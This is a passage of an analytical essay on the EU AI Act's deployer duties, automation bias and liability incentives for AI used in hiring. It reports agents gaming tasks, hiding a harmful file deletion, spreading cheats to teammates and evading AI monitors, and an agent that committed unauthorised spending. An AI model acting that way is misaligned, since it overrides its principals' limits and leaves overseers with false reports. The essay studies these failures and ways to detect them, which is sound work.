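The European Commission's official copy of *Article 14* requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. A developer can easily add an override button to a hiring model, but will find it much harder to help a recruiter interpret a ranking when nobody can read the reasons behind it.

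The deployer's own duties are mainly in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces in full.

| Duty | Can the hotel group meet it on paper? |
|---|---|
| Follow the developer's instructions | Partly, depending on what they require |
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Partly: a job description can grant authority, but support means giving them enough time |
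| Use relevant and representative input data, where the group controls the data | No, somebody has to check the data |
| Monitor the model on the basis of the instructions | Partly, depending on what they require |
| Suspend the model and warn the developer and the authority if it may present a risk | No |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Yes, once somebody has found one |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Yes |
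| Tell applicants that the group uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | Yes |
| Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Yes |

The duty to suspend is the most demanding, because it can stop the harm. But it applies only when the group has "reason to consider" that the model may present a risk, and a group that never tests the model's rankings may never have such a reason. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but its strength depends on the instructions the developer writes. If the instructions require only a monthly check of response times on a dashboard, the group could comply without ever comparing the model's rankings with a recruiter's.

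Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that discrimination can be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the group discovers that its model unlawfully ranks women lower, it must tell the developer at once and then the authority. This could help applicants at every other firm that uses the model. But the group may also have to report itself if it tests the model carefully and finds a breach.

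Article 14 also requires the developer to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the explicit duty falls on the developer, although the deployer controls some of the causes, such as a reviewer's workload. They think Article 26 plausibly obliges deployers to help too, as far as they control the causes of the bias. They warn that developers may treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice.

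An authority would struggle to prove that a reviewer relied too much on the model. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a single decision rarely shows bias, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect authorities to depend on experts who examine the working conditions and the records. If time stamps showed that a recruiter had approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that she had not read them.

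It may also be unclear what the reviewer should have noticed. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The deployer might still consider this fair, and selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The same rates across 10,000 applications would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even then, whether the ranking was lawful would depend on EU equality law, not on the developer's threshold.

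### Impact assessments and becoming a provider

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A city council that used the hiring model would have to make this assessment, but the hotel group would not.

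The council would have to describe how it uses the model, whom the model could harm and how, who oversees it, and what the council will do if the harm occurs, then send the results to the authority. It could meet most of this duty by completing paperwork, since Article 27 sets no level of risk at which a deployer must abandon the system. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of an earlier assessment made under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The hotel group will probably need a GDPR assessment anyway, and Article 26 requires the group to use the developer's information when preparing one.

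Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The hotel group could easily do the last of these. If the software firm had sold the model only for setting room rates and the group began using it to rank job applicants, the group would take on the provider's duties, including preparing technical documentation, maintaining a quality management system and formally assessing whether the model complies.

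When a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the 2026 amendment ordinarily requires the original provider to share documentation, describe known failures and allow access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not make that change. The provider can therefore avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms. A customer that ignores the sentence takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right to see the original provider's test results.

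Retraining a model can also make the group a provider, under a different test from the one in product liability. Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Retraining the hiring model to treat foreign qualifications more fairly might therefore make the group a provider, even if the change creates no new hazard. Reviewing the riskiest applications by hand achieves some of the same benefit without this legal risk.

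### How large are the fines, and does fault matter?

National authorities supervise ordinary deployers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive power over many AI systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, but that power does not cover unrelated firms that use the systems. If the hotel group's software firm had built its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the software firm and a national authority would supervise the hotels. A national authority that suspected the software firm of an infringement could ask the AI Office to act, but it might wait four months to learn whether the Office would.

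Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* lists them as amended. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the group's €225 million room revenue is €6.75 million, so its maximum fine is probably €15 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms. An independent hotel with a turnover of €5.6 million could be fined at most €168,000.

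Even a moderate fine could improve oversight if the authority can recognise sham oversight. The Act requires the group to have somebody oversee the rankings. In the earlier example, a clerk who signs everything costs €30,000 a year and a targeted review costs €40,000, excluding the tests that show where to look. If the fine for sham oversight were €200,000 and the yearly chance of detection were 5 per cent, the expected fine would be €10,000 a year, which equals the extra cost of the review. But if the authority accepted the clerk's signatures as oversight, even the maximum fine would give the group no reason to pay for the review.

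When setting a fine, an authority considers how many people were affected and how much damage they suffered, so harm can increase the fine even though a firm can breach the Act without causing any. The authority also considers what the firm gained, what measures it had in place, whether it reported the breach itself, and what it did to reduce the harm. The last two factors give a firm some reason to report and correct a fault it has found. A firm could get credit for real reviews, or just for a well-written policy if the authority doesn't look closely at its measures.

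Article 99 lists the "intentional or negligent character" of the breach as one more factor for a fine. Article 101, which covers developers of general-purpose models, allows fines only if the Commission finds intent or negligence. The difference suggests that an authority could fine a deployer that had taken reasonable care. But the GDPR also lists intent and negligence as factors, and the EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 Deutsche Wohnen judgment that authorities can fine only intentional or negligent GDPR breaches. The Court may well interpret Article 99 the same way. Whether it does may seldom matter, because a firm that assigns an untrained reviewer or ignores the instructions has usually been careless.

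Article 99's list of fines omits Article 27, which covers impact assessments. Countries must still set penalties for every breach of the Act, so the penalty for skipping an assessment may vary by country.

The Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. A rejected applicant can complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. Under Article 86, she can also ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The group can say that the model ranked her 212th and that recruiters read only the first 50 applications, but it can't reliably explain why the model ranked her there.

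These rights could still strengthen the incentive that other laws create, because applicants who don't know that a model ranked them seldom sue. If notices and explanations raised the share of wronged applicants who recover damages from one in three to one in two, the targeted review would save the group €112,500 a year in damages instead of €75,000.

### What applies in December 2026?

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The European Parliament and Council said this was because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

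| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as emotion recognition at work | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Permission for deployers to use sensitive data to look for bias | Since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
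| High-risk duties for safety components of regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Stanciuc notes that Arba Kokalari led Parliament's work on the amendment that delayed the Act. In October, Kokalari argued that the Act makes new liability rules unnecessary.

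The hotel group may never have to comply with Article 26 for its current hiring model. High-risk systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council say the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a hotel that first licenses an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 would probably be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private deployers have no deadline.

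This exemption gives the group a reason to keep an old model and refuse improvements. It may not last long for software that the developer updates every few weeks, but the Act is unclear about how large a change must be to end it. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as much the same as a substantial modification, which depends on which changes were foreseen in the first formal assessment. A model from before December 2027 may never have had that assessment.

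The amendment also weakened the duty to educate staff. Deployers once had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A hotel group that offers its recruiters a short online course may well comply.

Another change allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, such as invented applications, would not be enough. They must also protect the sensitive data, not share it with anyone, and delete it afterwards. This could help applicants by removing one legal obstacle to testing, but the European Parliament and Council expressly created no obligation to test.

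The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, left deployers' obligations to later guidelines, and the July amendment added Article 26 to the provisions that the Commission must explain. Guidance on these obligations could make sham oversight easier to recognise if it described, for example, how much time a reviewer needs for each application.

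### Can an applicant use the Act in a lawsuit?

National law mostly decides whether a breach of the Act helps a claimant, because the EU withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have linked such breaches to claims for damages. If a developer breaches the Act's safety requirements, a court may presume that its product is defective, but this helps someone with a physical injury, such as a scalded guest, and not an applicant who missed out on a job. A deployer's breach of Article 26 concerns how it used the model, so it doesn't by itself suggest that the model was defective.

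A deployer's breach of Article 26 could be good evidence of negligence. French courts generally treat the breach of a legal duty as a fault in itself. German law compensates claimants for the breach of a law meant to protect people like them. This would help applicants, since German negligence law doesn't ordinarily compensate purely financial loss. But a court would first have to decide that Article 26 is such a law.

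EU judgments on other safety rules differ on whether people harmed by a breach must be able to claim compensation. In 2017, in a case about faulty breast implants, the Court of Justice left it to national law whether a certifying body that neglected its duties was liable to patients. In 2023, it held that buyers of Mercedes cars with illegal emissions controls must be able to claim compensation, because the rules also protected individual buyers. The AI Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights would support a similar argument for applicants.

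The applicant must also show that she did not get the job because of the breach. Deleting logs too soon, for example, would not have changed her ranking. Her case is stronger if the group assigned oversight to an untrained clerk instead of a competent recruiter. In the earlier example, a recruiter who reviews a wrongly ranked application notices the error 60 per cent of the time. Some courts would accept that 60 per cent chance as proof that proper oversight would have helped her, but many European courts require more certainty. She would also have to show that the group should have reviewed her application.

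Complying with the Act doesn't give a deployer immunity, because Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer's other duties under EU and national law in place. A court may accept training records and regular reviews as evidence of reasonable care, but it could still find the group careless if it knew about a fault that the instructions didn't mention. Before December 2027, a court could also treat Article 26 as a description of what a careful deployer does, though the group could fairly reply that the duty did not yet bind it.

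Equality law gives some applicants a much stronger claim. In its 1990 Dekker judgment, the Court of Justice held that where a country uses civil liability to enforce equal treatment, an employer that discriminates is liable without proof of fault. This is liability for outcomes in hiring, and it applies whether a person or a model ranked the applicants. The employer can still justify a neutral criterion that disadvantages women, but it can't escape liability by showing that it supervised the model carefully.

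Opacity can also count against the employer. In the 1989 Danfoss case, an employer paid women less on average under a system that employees could not understand, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system did not discriminate. In the 2012 Meister case, the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination. By the same reasoning, a large gap between men's and women's rankings could oblige the group to justify a model it can't explain.

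The AI Act could help the applicant find that gap. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, an equality body that needs the group's logs can request them through the national authority. The group would then be much better off if it had already tested the model and corrected any unjustified disadvantage.

But equality law protects only certain characteristics, such as sex, age and ethnic origin. If the model marks an applicant down for a career break, she may have a claim if marking people down for this mainly affects women. If the model simply misreads her last job title, she has no claim under equality law and would have to rely on negligence or the GDPR. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions and allows compensation for damage from a breach.

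## Can people oversee an opaque model well enough for the incentive to work?

Liability can make the hotel group want fewer errors, but the group also needs a way to prevent them. The hiring example assumed that recruiters notice 60 per cent of the wrong rankings they review and never change a correct one. Experiments on people who work with automated advice suggest that both assumptions may be optimistic.

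### Reviewing one output at a time

Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence. In *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students who performed simulated flight tasks. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

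The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (about 89, against 84 for those without it). An aid can therefore improve results overall while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Similarly, an engineer may not check a working thermometer if the boiler model reports no problem.

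Adding a second reviewer may not help much. The same research programme found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make omission and commission errors. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

People also reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants identified something on their own, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

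This could ruin the hotel group's review, because most of the rankings recruiters see are correct. Suppose that making a correct ranking wrong does €5,000 of harm, the same as failing to catch a wrong one.

| Policy | Errors caught | Correct rankings reviewed | Share of correct rankings that recruiters can spoil before review costs more than it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 60 | 9,900 | 0.2% |
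| Review the riskiest 2,000 | 45 | 1,925 | 1.9% |

If a recruiter wrongly changed 1% of the correct rankings, she would spoil 99 rankings while fixing 60, so full review would be worse than no review even if her time were free. Targeted review would still be worth its cost.

The design of the task also affects how well people catch a model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the hotel group's software lets a recruiter approve a ranking with one click but requires a written reason to change it, she will probably approve too many. The group could easily fix this by asking for a short reason in both cases.

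The most encouraging evidence for liability comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. If so, a firm with money at stake should be able to get better reviews than these experiments did. But experts also know more than online workers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from motivation.

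### Do explanations help reviewers?

Having an opaque model explain each output has often produced disappointing results. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. Overreliance also fell when people could earn more for being right.

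Recent evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with help from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that giving such people useful assistance is difficult. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had participants make parole decisions with AI recommendations and found that explanations about fairness made the decisions fairer. Because it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, whether the advice was good or bad, it is better evidence about fairness than about catching errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, prefers a stricter measure that counts only cases where wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment.

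The hotel group should therefore want explanations that a recruiter can check against the application. If the explanation is that an applicant left her last job in 2019, the recruiter can see at once whether the model misread the date. If the explanation is "weaker overall fit", the recruiter can only agree or disagree. The recruiter can also test the first explanation by correcting the date and running the model again.

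### Does answering for results make reviewers better?

Liability makes the firm answer for results, and the firm can make its reviewers answer for them too. In an experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the others.

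Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps the experiment added little because professionals already feel responsible for a safe flight. Similarly, a hotel group that holds its staff accountable might change a conscientious engineer's behavior less than a bored clerk's.

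Psychologists distinguish judging people by their results (outcome accountability) from judging them by how they reached a decision (process accountability). Process accountability did better in early experiments. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that it made people's judgments better calibrated, so that, for example, events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under specific conditions. Tetlock summarised some of them for Government Executive (2017): people must know beforehand that they will answer to an audience they respect, must not know what that audience thinks, and must not feel pressure to defend what they have already done.

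Few of these conditions hold inside a firm that expects lawsuits. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out that participants in most laboratory studies didn't know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, so they had to think hard. Employees usually do know. If a manager checks only that a recruiter completed a twelve-item form, she can satisfy him without thinking hard about her answers. Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability may then encourage conformity, even to a defective procedure.

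*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about advertising. Having to justify a decision could lead managers to favour the style of reasoning their own department preferred. Similarly, a recruiter who answers to a manager with posts to fill may learn to review in whatever way fills them fastest.

Later experiments suggest that the better form of accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks but had no such advantage in complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit from process accountability. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found that people followed rules too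 closely under process accountability and strayed too far from them under outcome accountability. Group norms could reduce both errors.

The most realistic comparison lasted ten months. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to different kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament with 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. All received the same training. The researchers scored each group's average forecast on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

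| What forecasters answered for | Error score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and process equally | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers had not assigned people to that group at random. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best, as supporters of strict liability would hope. But those held accountable for their process wrote explanations that helped other people more. A company with forty hotels would want some accountability for process too, so that a recruiter who discovers how the model misreads foreign diplomas passes it on.

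Half of the process score depended on measurable habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how many links a forecaster included in each explanation. The researchers kept the exact list secret. If they had published it, forecasters could have added links without thinking any harder. People judged under a firm's written review procedure can usually read it, so they could game it in the same way.

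These studies mostly agree that accountability works when people know in advance that accuracy matters and can improve it. Process accountability suits tasks with a known good method, such as checking a shower's temperature with a thermometer, while outcome accountability suits tasks where nobody knows the best method, such as finding which applicants an opaque hiring model rates wrongly.

### Why a firm differs from a forecaster

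Forecasters in the tournament got feedback on their accuracy about three times a month. A liable hotel group learns about hiring errors from lawsuits, which arrive years later, if at all. Liability does little to improve a reviewer's skill if nobody tells her which of her decisions were wrong.

The group can create the missing feedback by planting errors. Suppose it gives a recruiter 50 invented applications with deliberately wrong rankings, mixed in with the real ones. At €20 each, this costs €1,000. A recruiter who catches 60 per cent of errors would find about 30, and one who catches 40 per cent would find about 20. Chance would usually move either figure by only three or four, so the group could tell the two recruiters apart fairly well. Real errors are rare, so planting some also keeps reviewers alert. However, the group can plant only the kinds of error somebody can think of, so this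 method doesn't measure whether recruiters would notice a new kind.

A firm's results also depend less on luck than a single reviewer's. Luck dominates the results of a recruiter who sees three or four real errors a month, but it matters much less across 10,000 applications. Strict liability can therefore hold the firm to its results without being very unfair, while the firm judges individual recruiters mainly on whether they catch planted errors and read the applications. The law doesn't require the firm to hold its staff accountable in the same way, and copying strict liability exactly would probably be a mistake.

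Tetlock's warning about defending past decisions also applies here. Someone who had no part in approving last year's rankings or buying the model should audit the rankings, rather than the recruiter or manager who made those decisions.

### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight think the person reviewing the model often serves mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Responsibility falls on a nearby human who had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the machine's maker and the machine's reputation.

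Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* discusses a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that people inevitably lose concentration when they watch a machine that is nearly always right. A driver watching the road might have braked in time, but Uber could have predicted that some drivers would stop watching, and only Uber could redesign the job.

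In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green, who studies public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. In his view, the policies make matters worse by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that its planned oversight works. The EU AI Act's duty to assign competent reviewers does not require such evidence.

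One reply is that firms can design better jobs for reviewers. Htin wants courts to treat a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in charge of a high-risk model without designing that person's job well. For example, a judge could write down her reasoning before seeing a risk score and reconcile the two if they differ. Training could cover the model's failures as well as its normal operation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error, but they look for remedies in the design of the system and the organisation as well as in the user.

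Recruiters at the hotel group could score an application before seeing the model's ranking. This takes longer than approving a ranking, so the group would probably reserve it for the riskiest applications. It also works only where the reviewer can judge the case without the model. Htin gives the example of a hospital AI that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. Asking a doctor to verify each result would be pointless, but the hospital could compare a few hundred results with later biopsies.

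Under strict liability, the hotel group must pay for a wrong ranking even if its staff behaved perfectly. Blaming the clerk doesn't reduce what it owes in court, so it has a reason to ask whether the clerk's job is possible. But the clerk can still lose his job, and the deployer can become a crumple zone itself. A small hotel that pays for faults in a model it can't change is in much the same position as the safety driver.

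### What a deployer can do without the model's reasons

Several precautions work even if nobody understands or reads the model's outputs. The hotel group can limit what the model can do, which is easiest for the hot-water plant. If a separate controller never lets the tank fall below 60 °C and a mixing valve cools the water at each shower, the model can choose only safe settings, so its opacity hardly matters.

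Limits on permissions do the same for AI agents. *Acting with AI* recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent in 2026 to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A spending limit of 500 francs, or a rule that the agent ask before committing to any payment, would have prevented this even if nobody had predicted that the agent would buy a sponsorship.

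Limits are much less useful for hiring, because no single ranking is obviously out of bounds. The group could let the model recommend applicants but not reject them. It could also interview 50 applicants a year chosen at random from below the cutoff. The interviews would take some of the managers' time, but they would show whether the model was discarding good people. Hiring a few of these applicants would also show how they perform in the job, which the group otherwise never learns.

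A firm can find errors before they hurt anyone by testing the model alongside its old process. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 applications while recruiters judge the same ones by hand. The recruiters don't see the model's rankings, and only their decisions count. At €25 per application, the manual review costs €25,000, plus perhaps €1,000 for a second recruiter to settle disagreements. If the model gets 1 per cent wrong, the trial finds about ten errors. Seven or eight of them would be in the riskiest fifth of applications, compared with two if errors were spread evenly.

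Ten errors are enough to confirm a suspicion but too few for a wide search. If the group already suspects that the model mishandles foreign qualifications, it can see that the errors cluster there. If it compares dozens of possible groupings, some will look bad by chance. Drawing half of the test cases from the categories it suspects would roughly double the number of errors found for the same money.

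The trial is worth €26,000 only if its results stay valid for long enough. In the earlier example, a conclusive test was worth about €21,000 a year to a liable group that put the chance of clustering at one in four. At that rate the trial would pay for itself in about 15 months, but it could lose money if the developer released a major update after six months. After the trial, the group can track error rates more cheaply by running a fixed set of old applications through each new version and examining only the rankings that changed.

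### Choosing a different model

A deployer that cannot correct a model may still be able to replace it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how much the choice of model can matter. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by appearing to complete a task without doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

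The table combines rates from the tracker with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
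| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a buyer should compare models and not just developers. Suppose the hotel group used an agent for 12,000 maintenance tasks a year and each cheat did €100 of harm. At the rates in the table, GPT-6.2 Astra would do €9,600 of harm a year and Gemini 4 Hydrogen €223,200. A reviewer who caught 60 per cent of Hydrogen's cheats would still miss about 890 a year, compared with 96 from Astra without any review. Switching models could easily be worth more to a liable group than hiring any reviewer.

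Published rates could also strengthen the developer's incentive, because in De Chiara, Manna and Singh's model, buyers pay more for accuracy only if they can observe it. A public tracker shows one part of an AI model's quality to every buyer, including small hotels that couldn't afford to test twenty models themselves.

The rates will probably differ in a hotel, where ordinary maintenance may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios do. The gap between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent is also too small to base a purchase on. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. That is plausible, but a developer could train a model to behave well on one type of task without changing its behaviour on others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make this harder.

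### What these tests miss

Tests may miss cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses another AI model to search agents' records for cheating, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, also warns of missed cases. It describes agents that solve a test by finding information they wouldn't have in real use, which can make a model look more capable than it is. A buyer who compares only success rates might therefore choose the model that is better at cheating.

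*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI judges, which can be unreliable, by building known shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. A hotel group could similarly ask an agent to confirm that every hotel has flushed its unused pipes, while leaving a few unflushed and making it possible to tick the box without checking. If the agent ticked the box for those pipes, the group would know it had cheated.

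Testing agents one at a time also reveals little about how they behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent then cheated, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. The cheating carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

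If agents at the forty hotels shared a work log, a false maintenance report from one could therefore spread to the others, and a model's low score when tested alone would offer limited protection. The group should remove the report from the shared log, not just mark it as rejected, and keep a copy where only people can read it. Alternatively, it could give each hotel's agent a separate log.

Public tests don't cover some of the group's risks. A low cheating rate doesn't show that a model reads foreign diplomas correctly or prices rooms competitively. The group may not know which underlying model its software firm uses, or when the firm replaces it, unless the contract requires the firm to tell it. For hiring, the group would still have to test the complete product on its own applications, and a small hotel with 60 applicants a year can't learn much from so few.

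## When do firms respond with paperwork instead of oversight?

Firms benefit from paperwork when a court or regulator judges them by the process it can see. A large hotel group can buy a written policy, a training course and an auditor's report, and so can a small hotel that can't learn much about its hiring model from 60 applicants a year. Such records usually cost less than oversight, and a lawyer can show them to a judge more easily than a recruiter can prove how carefully she read an application.

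### What a good file is worth

Suppose the hotel group can spend €15,000 a year on a file of policies, training certificates and signed checklists that doesn't change any rankings. The targeted review from the earlier example costs €40,000 and prevents €225,000 of the €500,000 in yearly harm. If every wronged applicant sues, the value of both the file and the review depends on how much the file reduces the damages.

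| Share of damages that the file removes | Damages the file avoids | Further damages the review avoids | Is the review worth €40,000 to the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €225,000 | Yes |
| 50% | €250,000 | €112,500 | Yes |
| 90% | €450,000 | €22,500 | No |

The first row shows pure strict liability. A good file is no defence there, so the group saves the €15,000 the file would cost and pays only for the review. In the second row, it pays for both. It drops the review only when the file removes more than about 82 per cent of the damages, because it then pays too little for the errors the review would catch to justify the review's cost.

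That threshold falls quickly when victims seldom sue. If one wronged applicant in three recovers damages, the review saves the group €75,000 when it keeps no file, and a file that removes 47 per cent of the damages is enough for the group to drop the review. Paperwork is therefore more likely to replace oversight in hiring than in running the boilers, because a burnt guest knows whom to sue.

These figures assume that the group can assemble the file without reviewing anything. A court that examined the recruiters' logs would make this harder.

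### How records regain their value under strict liability

Few real rules match the first row exactly. In the EU, a developer can use records of many tests that missed a defect to support the development risk defence. In an American design defect case, a file of rejected alternatives helps the developer argue that no safer design was reasonable.

Fines also give firms a reason to keep records, even when liability does not require proof of intent. The European Commission can fine a firm under competition law only for intentional or negligent conduct, and authorities that enforce the AI Act consider what measures the firm had in place when setting fines. Insurers similarly encourage paperwork when they ask for documented controls but do not test them.

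Firms can also use records to dispute causation. If a rejected applicant argues that a correct ranking would have got her the job, the employer can reply with interview notes that praise the people it hired. The notes may be honest, but a manager who expects lawsuits has a reason to write them for use in court.

Extensive paperwork can reduce what the group pays even if it persuades nobody. Suppose an applicant has a 60 per cent chance of winning €5,000, so her claim is worth €3,000 before costs. If the group hands over 4,000 pages of test reports and she must pay an expert €2,500 to answer them, she should accept any settlement above €500.

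Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would usefully reward a developer for building a temperature limit into its boiler model. But it could also reward safeguards that look thorough on a diagram and rarely stop anything, unless the court asks how often they worked.

### The incentive not to know

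A firm that expects courts to demand its records may decide not to create them. Suppose the hotel group has used its hiring model for two years and wrongly rejected 200 people, who lost €1 million between them. If one in three recovers their losses, the group expects to pay about €333,000. A test report that identified the errors could help the others sue, which could cost the group as much as €667,000 more. Even a one-in-ten chance of paying that full amount adds about €67,000 to the expected bill, while knowing where the errors cluster saves the group only about €35,000 a year if one in three recovers.

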